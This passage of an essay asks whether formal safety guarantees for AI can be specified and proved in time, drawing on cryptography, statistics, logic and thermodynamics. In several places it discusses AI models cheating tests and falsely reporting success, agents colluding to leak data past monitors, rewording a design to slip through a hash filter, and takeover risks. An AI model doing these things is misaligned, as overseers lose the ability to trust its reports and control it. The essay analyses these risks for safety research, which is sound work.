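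Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 7, and publishes 21 together with the number 5. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number r that shares no factor with 21 and sends the remainder when r² is divided by 21. To send a 1, the sender uses 5r² instead. If r is 2, the sender sends 4 for a 0 and 20 for a 1. The receiver divides the number by the secret prime 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1. When the primes have several hundred digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without knowing the primes.

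The definition and the scheme depended on each other. The definition required randomness because, if the published method always encrypted a given message in the same way, an eavesdropper could encrypt likely messages and compare the results with the intercepted ciphertext. The scheme supplied this randomness through r. Blum and Goldwasser later described the new guarantee as "perfect secrecy with respect to polynomial time eavesdroppers", on the assumption that factoring is hard.

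Shannon partly foresaw this kind of guarantee in the 1949 paper, where he also discussed practical secrecy, in which breaking a cipher is possible but takes too much work. However, researchers adopted polynomial time as their standard for feasible computation only in the 1960s, and public keys appeared in 1976. In 1949 Shannon could describe roughly what a practical guarantee would be about, but nobody could have defined it.

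### Privacy in published statistics

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar goal for databases, that published statistics should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without them. In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can achieve this. Suppose an outsider knows that Anna is 5 cm taller than the average woman in her town. If a survey then reports that the average is 165 cm, the outsider learns that Anna is 170 cm tall, even if she did not take part in the survey.

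Dalenius's goal has almost the same form as Goldwasser and Micali's, which is achievable. An encrypted message needs to inform only the receiver, who has a secret key, so the sender can hide everything from everyone else. Published statistics need to inform the same public from whom information about individuals must be hidden. A guarantee that is achievable in one field may therefore be impossible in another, even if the goals look alike.

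Dwork and three colleagues replaced Dalenius's goal with differential privacy, which limits how much difference one person's data can make. Let D and D′ be databases that differ in one person's data, and let M be a randomised method of publishing results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A thief says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The probabilities of giving a particular answer differ by at most a factor of 3 between any two people, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a share p of the people are thieves, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When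 40% say "yes", the researchers can estimate that 30% have stolen, but they cannot be sure about any individual.

Stanley Warner published a method of this kind in 1965, but no one stated the general guarantee it provides until four decades later.

### An exact specification that nobody could meet

In the 1920s David Hilbert specified the system, the property and the permitted grounds for proof in advance, as advocates of early specification recommend. He wanted mathematicians to express mathematics in formal axioms and then prove that nobody could derive a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, from them. The proof was to use only "finitary" methods, meaning elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which even sceptics would accept.

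Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 ended this plan. It showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so finitary methods cannot prove it either if, as most logicians think, arithmetic already contains them. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, but his proof uses a principle that goes beyond arithmetic. People who doubt arithmetic may also doubt that principle, so mathematicians got a weaker guarantee than the one Hilbert had asked for.

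Still, Hilbert's precision was useful because it made clear what would count as success, so Gödel could refute the plan within about a decade. A vague hope that mathematics was safe might have lasted much longer. An early specification can be worth writing down even if it turns out to be impossible to meet, as long as people treat it as a conjecture to test and do not rely on it in the meantime.

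### Engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of the most work an engine could get from heat until 1824. In modern form, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and releases waste heat at T_cold, both measured in kelvins, can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

1 − T_cold / T_hot

A heat engine running between boiling water at 373 K and surroundings at 293 K can turn at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, of the heat it absorbs into work. Raising the upper temperature to 600 K raises the limit to about 51%.

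Suppose an ideal reversible engine takes 100 joules from the boiler, does 21 joules of work and releases 79 as waste. Now suppose a better engine gets 30 joules of work from the same heat and releases only 70. Using 21 of those 30 joules to run the ideal engine backwards would take 79 joules from the surroundings and return 100 to the boiler. The boiler would end up unchanged, and 9 joules of heat from the surroundings would have become work. The pair could then run forever on the heat of the surrounding air, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out.

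Carnot's limit holds for every heat engine, including the diesel engines and gas turbines that nobody had built in 1824. This is good evidence that a theory can cover systems that do not exist yet. But engineers cannot use the limit to predict whether a particular boiler will burst, and Carnot derived it only after a century of experience with engines had made efficiency an obvious thing to study.

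Carnot based the limit on the idea that heat is a fluid that flows through an engine as water flows through a mill. Physicists later abandoned that idea but kept the limit, because they had found a better argument for it.

### Assumptions that fell in 2026

Guarantees in cryptography and computer science often depend on hardness assumptions, unproved claims that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. One of the best-known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables meets a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

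On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier with no human input. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c. The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, implies ETH and is therefore false too.

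The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Suppose someone wants to find k people who all know one another among n people. Checking every group of k takes about n^k steps, and researchers had proved that if ETH is true, no method is fundamentally better. That theorem is still valid, but because ETH is false, it no longer supports the conclusion, which Fortnow points out may still be true. The algorithm also doesn't improve on what was known for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

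The refutation has so far had no practical effect on solving 3-SAT. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction is about 1.05 for 1,000 variables, so the formula shows no saving over trying every choice. For the fraction to fall to 0.1, the number of variables would need to be about 6,000 digits long. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the refutation's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to avoid this.

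Suppose a developer had used ETH to prove that breaking some AI safeguard takes exponential time in the worst case. After October, attackers would be no better at breaking the safeguard, but the developer would have lost the proof and therefore the guarantee, because a guarantee requires grounds as well as safety.

A hardness assumption had failed in a more practical way that July. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and its designers hoped it would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.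 Attacking the larger versions is still impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove most of HAWK's advantage in efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK from the standards process on 29 July, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

HAWK relied on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they did not know whether anyone could. Claude found one. Daan van Gent, who had worked on the problem, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that this particular design was less secure than hoped, but that the underlying mathematics had not failed.

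Most hardness assumptions are unproven, and people trust them because experts have tried and failed to break them. AI systems can now make many more attempts in a short time. An assumption's record up to 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, but an assumption that survives the new attempts will deserve more trust than before.

Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secrecy does not have this weakness, because it does not mention factoring or any other particular problem. If factoring turned out to be easy, cryptographers could use schemes that meet the same definition under a different assumption. A guarantee for AI would last longer if researchers stated the desired property separately from the proof's assumptions, so that they could later replace a failed assumption and keep the property.

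### The case for specifying first

Popper's argument is about predictions, but a specification can be a requirement. A city can require new buildings to withstand winds of 200 km/h without predicting how architects will achieve this. Regulators could in principle do the same for AI systems that nobody has designed yet. This works only if the requirement is the right one and somebody can meet it. If a government had made Dalenius's goal a law, for example, it would have banned every useful statistic.

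Kosoy starts in a similar way, by writing down properties that would make an AI system safe and then looking for algorithms that provably have them. One of these properties is that an assistant must not make its user more likely to fail than the user would be working alone. This condition does not refer to any architecture, so people can state it before they know what future systems will look like. They still have to define failure and estimate how the user would have done alone. A proof would also have to deal with all the ways a particular algorithm can go wrong, and those are unknown until somebody has the algorithm.

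RESI proposes to study systems that do not yet exist by studying the constraints that any system must satisfy. Its founders are Goldwasser, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute. They point out that modern cryptography came from analysing what is and is not possible, not only from studying the ciphers of the time. Shannon's result about keys supports their point, since it applies to every cipher invented since 1949.

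Shannon's and Carnot's results, however, are limits on what designers can achieve, while an alignment guarantee has to establish that a system will behave well. In cryptography, positive guarantees came from particular schemes and from definitions that those schemes helped shape. RESI's plans allow for this by including mechanisms and demonstrations in real systems as well as definitions and impossibility results, and RESI does not claim to know yet what the final guarantee will be. Its argument is a good reason to start work on specifications now, but it does not show that anyone can finish them yet.

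### What people can specify now

Some properties depend only on what crosses a system's boundary, so people can specify them without knowing what is inside the system. Examples are "no message leaves this datacentre except through the monitored channel" and "the agent cannot spend more than $100 without a person's approval". Regulators can also set a limit on how often a system may fail, even if no one yet knows how to prove that the system stays within it.

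Such specifications must also cover combinations of systems. If each of ten agents can spend at most $100, the group can spend at most $1,000, so the guarantee still holds in a weaker form. A confidentiality guarantee may not hold at all. Suppose one agent can read private email but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send messages outside but cannot read the email. Neither can leak the email alone, but the first can leave notes that the second sends out. RESI aims to find out which guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions.

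Researchers can also state some open problems exactly, and AISI's agenda lists several. For example, in prover-estimator debate, the existing proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. AISI thinks exponential time is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

Another problem concerns backdoors, hidden changes that make a system misbehave on one particular trigger input. A defender who can efficiently learn a type of function from examples can also detect triggers efficiently, for instance by comparing the suspect system with a version they have learned themselves. AISI asks for a natural type of function that allows efficient detection but not efficient learning. An answer would be valuable because modern networks are too complicated to relearn from scratch just to check them.

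For other problems, people can state the goal but not yet the specification. For example, a system choosing among equally good solutions could pick the one that best serves a hidden aim. AISI wants methods that prevent this by forcing the choice to be random with respect to any such aim. Filtering solutions with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, would not be enough. If the developer accepted only solutions whose hash begins with ten particular bits, a system that wanted to submit a particular design could reword its description until the hash matched, which would take about 1,024 attempts on average. The restriction would have to apply to the design regardless of its wording, and nobody has a general definition of what makes two descriptions the same design.

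## Whether the theory could come in time

AI companies are continuing to develop AI without the missing definitions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

A theory can arrive after a technology and still make it safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood bridges better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Engineers could learn from each collapse before building the next bridge. But people might not get a second attempt after losing control of a very capable AI system, so the theory would have to come first.

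### Why understanding may help capability first

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment research could bring forward the systems it is meant to prepare for. He reasoned that people have to understand how a system works to aim it at chosen goals. He expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess of coincidences and makeshift solutions, so anyone who untangles it will notice parts that are inefficient or cause errors, and can then build a more capable system. Soares guessed that such flaws are easier to spot than misdirected goals, so the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment.

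The record of learning mechanics so far fits this prediction. The practical uses that Simon and colleagues list are scaling laws, the μP recipe for learning rates, better optimizers (the procedures that update the weights), and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The first three mainly help developers train stronger models for less money.

Other kinds of theory carry less of this risk. For example, a barrier function for a water tank does not make any language model more capable. Debate falls in between, since training with it can reduce reward hacking and also raise a model's accuracy. The risk is greatest for theories of how networks learn, which developers would need for a guarantee about the network itself.

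One critic of Soares replied that making a network generalise well may require different knowledge from rebuilding it as an efficient machine. The first might require knowing only how large-scale features of training shape the network's behaviour, while the second would require knowing its algorithms in detail. Singular learning theory is meant to provide the first kind of knowledge, but nobody has yet used it to choose an aligned solution over a misaligned one in a large model.

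Soares also observed that developers have made AI more powerful mostly by using larger networks and more data, without learning much about how the networks work. This suggests that a lack of theory is not limiting capability, so publishing more theory may speed up the race less than Soares feared. It also means that capability can keep growing without any theory.

Soares recommended stopping and finding another route to a good future, such as running copies of human brains on computers. That route may have the same ordering problem. A reader pointed out that it would probably require a better understanding of how brains work, which could also help people build more powerful AI.

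### Forecasts and hopes

Simon and colleagues expect that a theory can solve their ten open directions in the next decade, by about 2036, but they attach no probability to this forecast. The ten directions include predicting the exponents of scaling laws and defining what a feature is, but not determining a particular model's goals.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects advanced AI much sooner. In late November, he provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. If both forecasts are right, such a system will probably exist years before the theory is complete.

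However, failures could start to be catastrophic before minimal AGI, or later if people can still contain such a system. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a misaligned group of AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Some other statements about timing express hopes. RESI says its approach "has to be" fast enough, which states a need. It adds, as a reason for optimism, that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people work on the right questions. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) says that controlling an advanced system's motivations will require significant scientific progress, and hopes that AI labour will greatly accelerate it. Paul Christiano estimates a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time, which is more useful for planning because it allows for failure.

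### What partial results can do

Dalrymple and colleagues do not want safety to depend on finishing their whole programme. They describe quick partial successes as "plausible and useful", such as remote kill switches, verified sensors and geofencing, which keeps a machine within a set area. Because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive, they recommend an "anytime" portfolio of research. The term comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm can give a usable answer whenever someone stops it.

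They also expect some of the work to be reusable across models. Suppose a full set of safety tests costs $10 million for every new model, while a specification and a verification method cost $50 million to develop and $1 million to apply to each model. Over six models, testing would cost $60 million and verification $56 million. The saving disappears if new models differ so much that the specification has to change each time.

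Most of these early results protect an AI system's surroundings. AI can now write proofs about widely used software. These proofs give people more time to work on the system's goals, because a misaligned system would have to be more capable to do the same damage.

### How much time pauses have bought

Amodei writes that the question about slowing AI was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because studying alignment on the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

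A developer cannot easily get that time by acting alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down. The signatories also say that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

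In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment projects.

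The median estimate from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues, so it can begin the postponed training run with better methods.

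Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how a waiting period would affect two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

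| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. All the estimates depend on one family of models, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. Even the longest delay in the table is much shorter than Amodei's extra year or two.

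A waiting period has another advantage that these numbers don't reflect. As Amodei describes it, the rule forbids using the new model to increase capabilities, so the company could still use it for alignment research. For 60 days, the new model, as the best researcher available, would work only on safety. This would help useful insights arrive before dangerous ones, whereas a general slowdown delays both.

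Lifland doubts that a slowdown of a year or two would be enough, and thinks that making the risk very small requires many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A theory of alignment could help settle this dispute, because it would show what remains to be done.

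### What AI has proved

AI might instead make the theory arrive sooner. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

In November OpenAI released an AI solution to a major problem in linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under limits such as the supply of materials. Sophie Huiberts describes the solution in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The new algorithm is efficient, and its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been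 open since 1859, appeared the same month.

Mathematicians had stated all three problems precisely long before AI solved them. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that every zero of a certain function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Others can also check the solutions to all three step by step, without trusting whoever found them.

Reliable checking makes a huge search worthwhile. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts at a problem is correct, and agents make 30,000 attempts. On average three are correct, and a proof checker rejects all the others. Now suppose people judge the attempts by reading them, and accept every correct one and 1% of the wrong ones. They will accept three correct solutions and about 300 wrong ones, so about 99% of what they accept will be wrong. Making ten times as many attempts would multiply both numbers by ten and leave that percentage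 unchanged.

Alignment lacks a precise statement of what to prove. Even an exact statement can differ from what people most want to know. The Navier–Stokes prize rules allowed an outside force, so the September proof solved the prize problem without showing whether a fluid could reach infinite speed without one. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) discusses a heavily AI-assisted proof from November that it can. Mathematicians knew the two statements were different, but people who accepted a definition of safety might not notice a similar gap until a system exploited it.

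### How far AI can speed up alignment theory

Some parts of alignment theory are stated precisely, including the computational no-coincidence conjecture and AISI's question of whether the estimator in a debate needs exponential time. AI might settle either quickly. A refutation, like AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, would also be useful, because ARC would benefit from finding out early if one of its assumptions is false.

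RESI plans to use AI agents throughout its theoretical research, for example to suggest ideas, look for weaknesses in definitions, and write and check proofs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI optimises against measures of alignment, builds test environments and monitors other models, but that work is experimental and does not supply the missing definitions.

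The gain from AI depends on how much of the work it can take over. If a theory would take T years without AI, and AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the new total is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

If the theory would take people ten years and AI does half the work 100 times as fast, the total falls to about five years, because people still need five years for the other half. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the total falls to about 1.1 years, which is roughly the time left before 2028. As AI gets faster, the total soon depends more on how much work is left to people than on how fast AI can prove theorems.

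In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal methods. That work could then help people safely automate the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI doubt that automating the rest will be easy, even with this help. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear standard of success. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

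One such task is deciding how much a test on a weak, safe model reveals about a strong one. Another is combining evidence. Suppose three studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three would be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%, which is 50 times as high. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share mistakes.

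Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find than human errors, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. Training rewards output that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would, or use arguments that nobody can follow. Current models already misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

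Errors of this kind matter more if each generation of AI helps assess the next. If each assessment has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 90%. After one wrong assessment, a misaligned system could help assess its successor.

### Judging a definition that AI proposes

Suppose an AI system proposes to define an action as safe if its operator would not object after reading a full report on it. The system then proves that a new model takes only actions that are safe by this definition. A proof checker can verify the proof, but not whether the definition is a good one. A model could satisfy the definition and still do harm if its reports were reassuring enough.

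Simon and colleagues give three replies to the objection that human theory is pointless because AI will understand itself before people do. First, they say theory is already useful. Second, they think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory by itself, and expect human experts working with AI to make the breakthroughs. Third, they argue that people will need to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can understand gives them a way to start.

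The prediction that experts will stay involved looks weaker after the autumn of 2026, at least for precisely stated problems, since an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human input. The argument from oversight does not depend on that prediction, because even if AI produced the whole theory, people would have to understand its definitions well enough to decide whether to rely on them.

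People can test a definition without having invented it. They can check whether it classifies known cases correctly, ask AI to search for harmful systems that satisfy it, and compare it with definitions from other sources. In the 1930s, logicians gave several very different definitions of what a procedure can compute, and proved that the definitions all describe the same functions. This agreement helped persuade mathematicians that the definitions were right. Agreement between AI-proposed definitions would be weaker evidence if the AIs had similar training, because they could share a misconception.

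Soares worried that officials would not be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. As a test of real understanding, Soares suggested that researchers write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, or predict a system's strange failures before anyone observes them. An official who doesn't understand the theory behind a prediction can still check whether it came true.

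A theory can pass many such tests and still fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted the motions of the planets very accurately, but it gives less than a third of the energy needed to bring a spacecraft to 90% of the speed of light. Before Einstein, one of the few signs of a problem was a drift in Mercury's orbit that differed from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. A theory of AI may look as successful in the laboratory, and its first test under new conditions could be a system that has a real opportunity to take power.
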